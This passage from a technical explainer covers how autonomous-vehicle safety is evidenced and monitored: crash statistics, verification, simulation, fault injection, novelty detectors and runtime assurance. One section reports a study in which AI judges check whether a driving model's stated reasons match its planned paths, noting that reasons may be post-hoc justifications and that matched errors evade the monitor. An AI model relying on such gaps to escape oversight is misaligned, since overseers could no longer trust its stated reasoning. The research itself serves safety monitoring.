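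These deaths have to be counted because the human figure of 1.09 includes every death regardless of blame. A fleet with exactly that rate would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and it would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. Two deaths therefore can't show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than an average human driver. The benchmark is also crude, since it covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo's online safety report, *Safety Impact*, gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because the fleet has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

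The evidence on injuries is much better. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an upward correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about fifty.

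The company calculated these figures itself, though from crash reports that US law requires. The main peer-reviewed version is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles. It found fewer injury crashes overall. The largest reduction, 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. None of its eleven crash types showed a statistically significant increase. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance data over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars.

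The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The researchers read the written account of each crash reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes qualified, because companies had to report even trivial contact. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

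The averages combine results that vary considerably by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. The benchmark may explain part of the San Francisco result, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars in the city with people driving across the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo weights its own benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured.

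The other companies don't publish their mileage, so no similar crash rates exist for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and covers every company that files reports. But this method can't distinguish between two companies with the same mix of crashes, even if one company's cars crash ten times as often.

### What an update does to the evidence

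All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver, but Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times. It pools the miles from every version because splitting them would reduce statistical power.

If each version of the controller stays in service for one quarter, it drives about 50 million miles. Even if no one dies, that distance shows with 95% confidence only that the version's death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. Engineers would replace the version before it had driven far enough to show more.

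Suppose an update fixes several known weaknesses but introduces a new one that kills someone every 20 million miles on average. There is a 95% chance that the new fault kills no one in the next million miles. The 271 million miles driven before the update can't reveal the fault, because those cars didn't have it. With conventional software, an engineer who changes the code for parking can often argue that the code for motorways is untouched. Retraining a network can alter millions of its internal numbers, so it is harder to say which of its abilities have stayed the same.

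Miles driven by earlier software versions still provide some evidence about the next one. Teoh and colleagues point out that their 68% reduction is similar to those that earlier studies found for Google's cars in 2017 (64%) and for Waymo in 2024 (55%), which suggests that the company's development process has kept producing safe versions. How far this evidence about the process applies to the next version is a matter of judgement.

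Bayesian statistics can make the judgement explicit. Suppose engineers are 80% sure that an update causes one death per billion miles, and 20% sure that it causes 50. After 50 million miles without a death, their confidence in the lower rate should rise to 98%. If they had started at 50%, it would rise only to 92%. The starting figure has to come from other evidence, such as tests, analysis or the record of earlier versions. Several statisticians responded to the RAND report with similar methods, designed to avoid overstating safety. Companies also release a new version to a few cars before the whole fleet, which limits the harm if it is less safe than they expected.

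### A model in place of miles

Another approach is to calculate the accident rate from the reliability of the parts. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a car that is always in one of eight states, defined by whether it is in an intersection or between intersections, whether it is fast or slow, and whether it is braking for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these states. The modelled car may overlook a hazard, notice it late, or notice it and respond wrongly. Some of these errors lead to an accident, and software computes the probability that the car has had one after a given number of hours.

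In one experiment, perception is perfect, but the driving policy (the planner together with its safety monitor) fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ while a hazard is present. After 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving, the probability of a serious accident is 1.2% and the probability of a minor one is slightly over 2%. Popov and colleagues conclude that a total above 3% "seems to indicate poor safety".

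The conclusion depends on an assumed failure rate of 10⁻⁵, chosen to explore its consequences because there were no data from which to measure it. The model includes only hazards that call for braking and leaves out accidents that even a perfect system could not avoid. The failure rate also appears to be per hour, like the other rates in the model. If so, a car that constantly faced hazards would have about a 9% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, so the result of 3% implies that the car spends about a third of its time braking for hazards. That may be right for a busy road with many intersections, but it is surely too high for a motorway.

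Whether 3% is poor also depends on what it is compared with. At 60 km/h, 9,100 hours is about 546,000 km, so the modelled car has one accident every 17 million km. By the RAND report's figures, US drivers have a reported crash about every 0.85 million km and an injury about every 2 million km. Popov and colleagues give the average German driver's rate as 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, about three times the modelled car's. The modelled car looks worse only when its serious accidents, one every 45 million km, are compared with US road deaths, one every 150 million km or nearly that, and many serious accidents kill nobody.

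Reducing the policy's failure rate tenfold reduced the accident probability by roughly the same factor, whereas a delay in noticing hazards had little effect. A designer can use these results to decide how reliable each part needs to be, but still has to demonstrate that reliability. By the same formula as before, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 hours of facing hazards without a failure, and showing one below 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million.

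### Proving things about a network

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to cover infinitely many at once. An engineer chooses a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

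Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums followed by a simple function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose *y* is a steering correction in degrees that must never exceed 1.5. The quickest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the smallest and largest values each quantity could have. Here *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the same is true for *b* − *a*. Adding the two upper limits gives a bound of 2, which exceeds 1.5, so the method fails to prove that the correction is safe.

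In fact, *y* never exceeds 1. The second term is zero when *a* is larger, and the first is zero when *b* is larger, so *y* is the distance between the two numbers. The interval method overestimates the maximum because it treats the terms as unrelated and allows both to be 1 at once. Its bound is never too low, so any proof it produces is valid. But the bound can be too high to be useful, and in a deep network the excess tends to grow with every layer.

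A verifier can recover the lost precision by splitting the problem into cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, the network reduces to *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1, and the other case is just as easy. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Alternatively, the verifier can replace each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For a number *z* between −1 and 1, the line (*z* + 1)/2 will do. Adding the lines for *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* gives

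(a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

which is the exact maximum, with no splitting, because *a* and *b* cancel out. Real networks are rarely so convenient. The leading verifiers therefore compute bounds from straight lines and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier that could handle networks for a real application. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose designers had compressed a huge table of advice into 45 small networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues proved that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took hours, and some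 attempts ran out of time.

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. A tool called α,β-CROWN won every round from 2021 to 2025, and problems on the ACAS Xu networks that once took hours now mostly take seconds. The competition has also included VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the proofs for VGG-16 cover only tiny changes to the pixels of particular photographs, while the ACAS Xu properties apply to whole regions of airspace. If the pixel changes are small enough, most ReLUs stay on the same side of zero and need no splitting, so even a very large network can be tractable.

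Driving models have grown faster than the capacity of verifiers to check them. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that NVIDIA released for research in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters. That is over 70 times as many as VGG-16 and about 750,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Alpamayo 1 is also a transformer, the architecture behind chatbots. Transformers multiply internal signals together, which makes them harder to bound tightly than a ReLU network.

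Deciding what to prove is a deeper difficulty, and faster computers would not remove it. For ACAS Xu, engineers can express "another aircraft straight ahead and approaching" as ranges for five numbers, but no one can express "a pedestrian is on the crossing" as ranges for 6.2 million pixel values. Engineers can state a narrower property: if the network detects the woman in a particular photograph, it still detects her when every pixel changes by up to 1%. Proving this rules out a real kind of failure, but low sun changes many pixels by far more than 1%, and the proof assumes that the answer for the original photograph was right.

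A proof about one camera frame also doesn't cover what happens next, because the car's steering changes what the camera records a moment later. A proof about a whole manoeuvre has to include the car, the road and the other drivers. Researchers can do this for small systems with simple physics, but engineers more often verify a simple supervisor that can overrule the network.

### Coverage and simulator error

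Simulation is a middle option between road testing and proof. It lets developers crash a vehicle without harming anyone and test it under low sun for as long as they need. Developers usually report how thoroughly they have tested as coverage, which is the share of items on some list that their tests have included. High coverage can therefore be misleading if the list leaves out something important.

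Developers of ordinary software often track which lines of code their tests have run, and a line that no test has run is an obvious gap. This hardly works for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every image. Developers of driving systems therefore list situations to test. They might describe a pedestrian crossing by ten features, including her walking speed, the height of the sun, the colour of her coat and how wet the road is, with ten values for each. That makes 10 billion combinations. Testing them all at one second each would take a single computer over 300 years, although 10,000 computers would finish in less than two weeks.

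Developers can instead test every pair of values at least once, which can be done in a few hundred tests. These tests would cover low sun with a pale coat, low sun with a wet road, and a pale coat with a wet road, but they might never include all three together, which is the combination that hid the woman in the glare. If nobody listed coat colour as a variable, the developer can report 100% coverage without testing any pale coats against the sun.

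Coverage also can't be used to estimate an accident rate, because a list of situations doesn't show how often each one occurs. That requires a simulator that produces situations about as often as they occur in real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one. Its developers ran about 6,000 episodes with the planner from Autoware, an open-source driving system, and found one crash every 240 miles, which they put at about 2,000 times the human rate.

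The planner also received the true position of everything around it, so the result includes no perception errors. The same planner with real cameras would presumably do worse. On the other hand, a simulator registers every contact, while human crash statistics mostly omit minor bumps. If the simulated drivers are less willing than real ones to brake for a hesitant car, some of the crashes are due to them. These differences don't easily explain such a large gap, but they would matter a great deal in deciding whether a car is 20% better or 20% worse than a human driver.

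If a simulation is based on a wrong estimate of how often dangerous events happen, its estimated crash rate will also be wrong. Developers commonly simulate these events more often than they occur in real traffic, to avoid simulating millions of uneventful miles, and then correct the crash rate to compensate. Suppose they make sudden cut-ins a thousand times as common and count 50 resulting crashes in a million simulated miles. The corrected estimate is 50 crashes per billion miles. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the developers believed, the true figure is 150, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

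Some failures never appear in simulation. If a fifth of a car's real crashes come from effects the simulator can't reproduce, such as the way glare spreads across a dirty lens, fixing every simulated crash still leaves that fifth. When Waymo recreated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids the mistakes people make. But the scenarios came from human crashes, so they are unlikely to include mistakes that only a machine would make.

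### Is large-scale testing enough?

There is a reasonable case that a very long driving record is enough evidence of safety in practice. Nobody formally verifies human drivers either. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and relies on the fact that people who pass usually drive tolerably well. Waymo's cars have driven much farther than any human, and police reports, insurance claims and an independent institute all suggest that they drive safely. Waymo also cites RAND research in which deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevented more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones.

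This argument seems right for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. Several separate datasets are evidence against the claim that the company's cars injure people more often than human drivers do.

But Waymo collected this evidence after deployment. Kalra and Paddock argued that a company can't collect it beforehand, and a new company with 2 million test miles can't use Waymo's record to show that its own system is safe. Waymo doesn't rely on that record to decide what to release either. It says it judges each version against internal criteria and a separate safety case before release, then uses the crash data to check whether that process worked. Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a system "safe", since that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

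The comparison with a driving examination also fails for a fleet. A human driver's bad habit affects one car, but thousands of robotaxis run the same networks, so an unfamiliar condition, such as the first heavy snow in a new city, can cause the same mistake in hundreds of them on the same morning. The mileage formula treats each mile as an independent trial, so it gives too much confidence when failures cluster this way.

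Average crash rates reveal especially little about degraded internal states, because a well-maintained fleet spends so little time in them. Suppose Waymo's cars drive one mile in 100,000 with a misaligned camera that nobody has noticed. That would be only about 2,700 of their 271 million miles. If the fault caused an injury crash every thousand miles, a very dangerous rate, it would have added about three crashes to a total of roughly 180. That is too few to notice in the overall rate, so the car itself has to detect the misaligned camera while it is driving.

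## How can a machine detect that its own state is degraded?

A car can detect that its camera is misaligned only by comparing the camera's images with something else, such as radar echoes or its own motion. Most detectors rely on such comparisons and work best where a second answer is easy to get. Two processors that run the same program on the same data should agree to the last digit, so any difference is a sign of a fault. Two sensors never agree exactly, so engineers have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. When a neural network reports that a crossing is empty, the car may have no independent answer to compare with that report.

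### Checking the computer

The simplest detector is a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down independently of the main program. The program has to reset it regularly, say every 50 milliseconds. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and restarts the computer. But a program that is producing wrong results can still reset the timer on time. *VAP* (2024), a paper on protecting autonomous machines from hardware errors, points out that a restart solves a hang or a crash, while silent data corruption, in which the computer carries on with a wrong value, can cause more severe errors.

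Error-correcting memory catches some of these wrong values. It stores a few check bits with each word of data, and each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A single flipped bit causes mismatches in a unique combination of groups, so the memory can identify the bit and flip it back. This would have repaired the stored distance that jumped from 40 m to 104 m. The usual code corrects any single flip in a word and detects any two but cannot correct them, while three or more may go undetected. Error-correcting memory also protects data only in storage, so if a processor adds two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong sum with valid check bits.

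Engineers can catch calculation errors by running the same program on two processor cores in lockstep and comparing their outputs at every clock cycle. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names two commercial examples, the Arm Cortex-R52 and the Renesas RH850, both fairly small processors. Lockstep more than doubles a core's area and power consumption, which is too much for the large, fast cores that automated vehicles increasingly need.

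A method that uses fewer resources is to have several small cores re-run segments of the large core's work shortly afterwards. Earlier such designs checked application programs but not the kernel, the central part of the operating system. The kernel accounted for only about 5% of computing time, yet leaving it out kept nearly all of the embedded test programs below 90% fault coverage, which Wang and colleagues give as the requirement for level B (level C requires 97%). Their design also checks the kernel. It slows the large core by about 2% and detects errors within microseconds.

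Comparing two cores' outputs reveals only errors that affect just one core. If both cores run the same pedestrian detector on the same glare-filled image, they miss the same pedestrian and the comparison passes.

A correct answer can also arrive too late. In *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yano and Azumi (2026) report that Autoware, the open-source driving system, has to update the vehicle's position within 20 milliseconds and starts tracking objects every 100 milliseconds. They argue that rare missed deadlines can't be ruled out, because computing time depends on the scene and the processors' other workload. They therefore want software to detect a likely miss while the computation is still running. For example, a monitor can raise an alarm if object detection in a crowded square has completed only a fifth of its steps after half its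 allotted time.

A system can meet every deadline and still act on old data. Suppose perception, planning and control each wait up to 100 milliseconds for their input and then take 100 milliseconds to process it. Each stage is on time, but the braking command may be based on an image that is 600 milliseconds old. In that time, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 9 m. Software can catch this by carrying the image's timestamp through every stage and checking the image's age at the end. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that counts a sensor frame as dropped if it is delayed beyond the perception model's tolerance, since a missing frame is easier to detect than a late one.

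### Flipping bits on purpose

Engineers use fault injection to find out how many hardware errors get past these checks. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), now mainly of historical interest, ran NVIDIA's driving software through 2,400 simulated motorway drives and corrupted one result in the graphics processor during each. About 7.35% of the faults crashed or froze the software, which a watchdog can detect. Another 1.9% changed a steering, throttle or brake command without any sign of an error. The rest, about 91%, changed no command. Silent changes therefore made up roughly one in five of the faults that had any observed effect.

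None of the silent errors endangered the car, largely because the software recalculated its commands from new data a fraction of a second later. With no hazards in 2,400 trials, the 3/*n* rule puts the hazard rate below about one in 800 faults with 95% confidence, at least for those three motorway scenarios.

Randomly chosen single faults had caused no hazards, but most of those the researchers chose deliberately did. In urban scenarios with Baidu's Apollo software, they used a statistical model to find moments when the car had little safety margin. They then corrupted a single output of one software module, for example by making an obstacle disappear. Of 561 such faults, 460 (82%) led to a hazard, nearly always an accident involving a pedestrian.

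Jha and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied what happens when faults do corrupt a network's weights in memory. A wrong weight affects every later frame until the software reloads it. In a simulator, the researchers flipped two bits at a time in the network of openpilot, a driver assistance program. Flipping two random bits made almost no difference. But when they searched for the most damaging bits and flipped them at the worst moment, the car left its lane in 76% of runs, and 85.5% of runs ended in an accident.

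Neither study gives the rate of dangerous faults on real roads. A production system has over 53 billion possible double flips, so an accidental one is very unlikely to be among the worst, though an attacker could target one of those. Standard error-correcting memory would detect a double flip but not repair it, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether an alarm would have reached the driver in time.

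Random injections may also use the wrong kinds of error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class graphics processor and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors. Studies that flip one bit at a time therefore miss most of the patterns such faults produce.

### Checking the sensors

Software can detect many blocked sensors from their own data. Mud on a lens leaves a blurred patch that stays in one place while the rest of the image moves. Dirt on a lidar's cover produces echoes from a few centimetres away and leaves fewer than expected from farther away. These checks can raise false alarms, for example when a clean camera faces a white wall and records very little detail.

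Misalignment, such as the two-degree error that the car-wash brush caused, is harder to find. Software can subtract the radar's bearing from the camera's for each vehicle ahead. If measurement noise scatters these differences by about 1.5 degrees, a two-degree difference for one vehicle could easily be noise. But if the errors are independent, the scatter of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. After 100 vehicles it is 0.15 degrees, and an average difference of two degrees is more than 13 times that.

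The comparison shows that the two sensors disagree, but not which one has moved. If a lidar agrees with one of them, the other has moved, unless the brush bent a bracket that holds both the lidar and the camera. In that case, the lidar and camera could still agree because they moved together.

Sensors can disagree even when they are all working properly. Yano and Azumi note that lidar and camera results don't necessarily describe the same instant. If the camera image is 80 milliseconds older and an oncoming car is closing at 30 m/s, the two sensors' positions for the car will differ by 2.4 m. A radar may also return a strong echo from a metal drain cover that the camera network correctly ignores. Engineers therefore have to allow for some disagreement, and a fault small enough to fall within that allowance can go undetected.

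A second sensor doesn't help if the software handles disagreement between sensors badly. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* describes the 2018 tests of openpilot, in which the program alerted the driver and stopped steering when radar or camera data were unavailable. When the tests supplied false radar distances instead, correct camera data did not prevent collisions. The program used both sensors to calculate the distance to the car ahead, but its method of combining them did not adequately offset the bad radar data.

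A car with only one type of sensor has fewer kinds of measurement to compare. If it has eight cameras, it can still compare overlapping images with each other and the motion in them with its wheel speeds, which should expose one blocked or crooked camera. But low sun or fog can reduce the contrast in several cameras at once. Their images may then match even though they all miss a pedestrian in a pale coat, whom radar might have detected.

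Without a second type of sensor to check the cameras, software has to judge visibility from the images themselves, as Tesla's degradation detector does. This is difficult because the software can detect no objects either when the road is empty or when fog hides it. Adding other types of sensor reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because thick fog impairs lidar as well as cameras.

### Checking the network

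A network can give a wrong answer from clean data on healthy hardware, and its own confidence score is a poor guide, as with the swan-shaped float that it labelled "vegetation". One remedy is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how far they disagree. If *M* networks give the answers *y₁* to *y_M*, with mean *ȳ*, the disagreement is their standard deviation:

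s = √( Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / M )

Suppose five networks give the probability of a pedestrian as 0.90, 0.85, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.57 and their standard deviation *s* is 0.35, and this much disagreement is a good reason for caution. But if all five give 0.02, *s* is zero whether or not a pedestrian is there. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail in the same cases, and running five of them takes about five times as much computing as running one.

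Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data. The distance is not between pixels but between features, the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested a common version on two driving networks. They rescaled the features, compressed them to 128 numbers, and fitted a mixture of 32 to 64 bell-shaped clusters to the features from training. For a new input with features *z*, the novelty score is

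score(z) = −log Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

where *πₖ* is the share of the training data in cluster *k*, and *N* is the density at *z* of a bell curve with centre *μₖ* and spread *Σₖ*. A high score means that *z* lies far from every cluster. The formula guarantees nothing about safety. It assumes that the training data cover normal driving and that errors happen mostly on unfamiliar inputs.

That assumption held moderately well for LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps. Given one frame with a large map error and one without, the best-performing novelty score was higher for the bad frame 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For VAD, an end-to-end planner, the corresponding figures were 50% with features from the front camera and 53% with features from its overhead view. The VAD results show that a planner can often fail on scenes that look familiar. They don't show that the method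 would miss something unfamiliar, such as a carnival float, because the test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames.

A monitor trained on examples of failure did much better. It used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, and ranked VAD's failures correctly 90% of the time. Adding the network's internal features did not improve it. However, a frame counted as a failure if the plan would newly cause a collision or if it differed from a human driver's path by more than 2 m on average, which includes harmless differences in speed. For plans that came within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian, the figure fell to 70%. The test also compared the planned paths with recordings instead of driving them.

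Reconstruction error is a third way to measure novelty. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. One trained only on normal driving should rebuild unusual images badly. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, trained two types of autoencoder on about 126,000 simulated camera images and set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of normal readings should exceed it. They then tested both on 100 driving plans, nine of which were unsafe. The better one flagged three of the nine unsafe plans and raised false alarms on 16 of the 91 safe ones (18%). The simulator may have increased the false alarm rate, because it distorts images when the car leaves the originally recorded path.

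### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

All these scores need a threshold. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing one with a known false-alarm rate. An engineer records *n* normal runs that played no part in training, takes the highest score in each, and sorts these from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most *α*, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

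where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and *α* = 5%, *k* is 95. A new normal run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its score has at most a 5% chance of landing above the 95th.

This proof requires no knowledge of how the network works, but it assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. If a robot moves to a dimmer warehouse and all its scores rise, false alarms can exceed the guaranteed rate even though nothing is wrong. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while catching only about 5% of failures.

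A low false-alarm rate also requires a lot of data. For *α* = 0.1%, the engineer needs at least 999 normal runs, because with fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

Several recent failure detectors use conformal thresholds to monitor vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and written instructions into movements. *FailureSpot* (2026) varies the threshold during a task because scores rise and fall even when a robot arm succeeds. It sets the threshold from successful runs of familiar tasks and tests it on unfamiliar ones, where the formal guarantee no longer applies. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this problem by adding deliberately altered runs to the training and calibration data.

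*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. One score rises when the robot behaves erratically, and the other can rise earlier, before its movements look wrong. The paper tested this detector on six real-world tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy. Combining scores this way catches more failures but can also cause more false alarms. Two detectors that each give false alarms on 5% of normal runs may together give them on as many as 10%.

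### Comparing a car's plan with its stated reasons

Some driving models produce an explanation as well as a path, so a monitor can compare the two. At each planning step, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short reason, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", and then outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues tested whether a mismatch between the reason and the path could serve as a warning.

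Annotators reviewed 150 pairs of a driving model's reasons and paths, collected from simulated copies of real drives. They first judged the reasons alone and found a third unreliable, usually because the reasons described the scene wrongly. In one case, the model proposed keeping its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasons, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

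The monitor gives the reason and the path to a second AI model, called the judge, which scores how well they match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The best version also measures the path's distance from the centre of the lane. In one case, the stated reason was to nudge left around a bin, but the road curved right and the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. Relative to the lane, the path did move left as stated, from 0.96 m right of centre to 0.54 m left of it. With lane measurements, the most accurate judge's false alarms fell from 15 to 4 and its detections rose from 18 to 21.

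| Judge, with lane measurements | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo can make a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but one check by DeepSeek's model takes about 3.7 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 56 m. The only judge fast enough to check nearly every plan raised false alarms on 30% of the matching pairs.

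A mismatch is also only loosely related to danger. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe. The best monitor flagged seven of them, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, it flagged seven. These samples are small, and a single annotator labelled most of the main set.

The other two unsafe paths matched their stated reasons. A match doesn't show that either the reason or the path is right, because the same network produced both from the same images. If the network misses the woman in the glare, it can state that the crossing is clear and plan to accelerate, and the monitor will find that the two match. In another of the 150 pairs, the model proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was coming the other way. A path that did this would match its stated reason and could cause a fatal crash.

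The written reason may also be a justification that played no part in choosing the path. This seems less of a worry for Alpamayo 1.5, since Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which its reasoning influenced its actions. But that influence also means that a mistaken reason can produce a mistaken path, in which case the two will agree. A mismatch is more informative, since it shows that either the reason or the path is wrong, though not which. The monitor also depended on people to remove the unreliable reasons beforehand, which nobody can do in a moving car.

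### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a car's state is degraded for one second in every 10,000. A detector checks once a second, catches 99% of degraded seconds, and misfires on 0.1% of healthy ones. In 10,000 seconds it will correctly detect 0.99 degraded seconds on average and raise about ten false alarms in the other 9,999. The probability that a given alarm is right is

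(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the car gets about 3.6 false alarms an hour, and a fleet of 1,000 cars gets one every second.

Published tests can make a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary driving, because the tests contain so many failures. In the main VAD test by Advani and colleagues, 31% of the frames were failures. In the comparison of reasons and paths, 26% of the pairs were mismatches, and 84% of the best monitor's alarms were right. If only one plan in 1,000 were a mismatch and the monitor were otherwise just as accurate, about 1.5% of its alarms would be right. The true figure could be higher, since the researchers chose varied scenes and ordinary driving may produce fewer false alarms.

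Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real problems. If the detector in the example misfired one-tenth as often but caught only 80% of degraded seconds, 44% of its alarms would be correct, and it would raise a false alarm about every 2.8 hours.

With Opus 5.5 as the judge, Yu and colleagues could detect all 26 mismatches by raising an alarm at any score below 5, but only 34% of those alarms were correct. If they raised an alarm only at a score of 1, 88% were correct, but they detected just seven mismatches. The best threshold depends on what the car does after an alarm. A false alarm that slows the car slightly does little harm, while one that stops it on a motorway could cause a crash.

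### Waiting for a second alarm

A persistence filter raises the alarm only if the detector fires several times in a row. In the example, if false alarms in successive seconds were independent, two in a row would have a one-in-a-million chance, and the car would get about one false alarm every 278 hours instead of 3.6 an hour. But causes such as low sun or a dirty lens often last many seconds. If half of all false alarms come straight after another one, the filter removes only half of them, and the car still gets 1.8 an hour.

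Yu and colleagues tried such filters on 92 of their pairs, 25 of them mismatches, with Qwen as the judge and plans 0.1 seconds apart. Requiring two alarms in a row cut false alarms from 16 to 2 but cut detected mismatches from 22 to 15. Requiring three in a row missed another four mismatches without removing any more false alarms.

The delay uses up part of the fault-tolerant time interval. In the earlier example of the stationary lorry, half a second was enough to turn a safe stop into a collision.

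Long filters therefore suit faults that develop slowly or persist, such as the camera that the brush knocked askew, as long as the error isn't already large enough to cause a crash. They are too slow for a sudden error near a pedestrian. At the crossing, the car hit the woman 1.6 seconds after it moved off, so a detector that waited for three alarms, one second apart, would have reported the fault only after the collision.

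## How can a simpler system overrule a learned controller?

An alarm protects people only if it changes what the car does. In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control from an untrusted controller, here the learned one, to a simpler trusted one before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the simpler controller, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing that argument. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count this among the main advantages of the approach. They also warn that runtime assurance increases confidence in a system but does not replace confidence in the main controller.

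### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance derives from Simplex, which Danbing Seto and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely on a running system. Simplex has an advanced controller, a trusted backup, a monitor and a switching rule. In a car, the advanced controller could be a neural network that drives, and the backup a short program that brakes in lane at 6 m/s². The monitor would track the car's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle.

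The switching rule has to act before a crash is imminent, while the backup can still prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph, which hasn't yet broken any safety limit but can't be stopped in time by any brakes. The rule therefore needs two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that breaks no limit, and the smaller recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can keep the car in the safe set from then on.

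The advanced controller may keep control only if every state the car could reach before the next check is in the recoverable set. Otherwise the backup takes over now, while it can still succeed. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with checks every *T* seconds, a maximum acceleration of *a* and backup braking of *b*, the backup has to take over if the distance is less than

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

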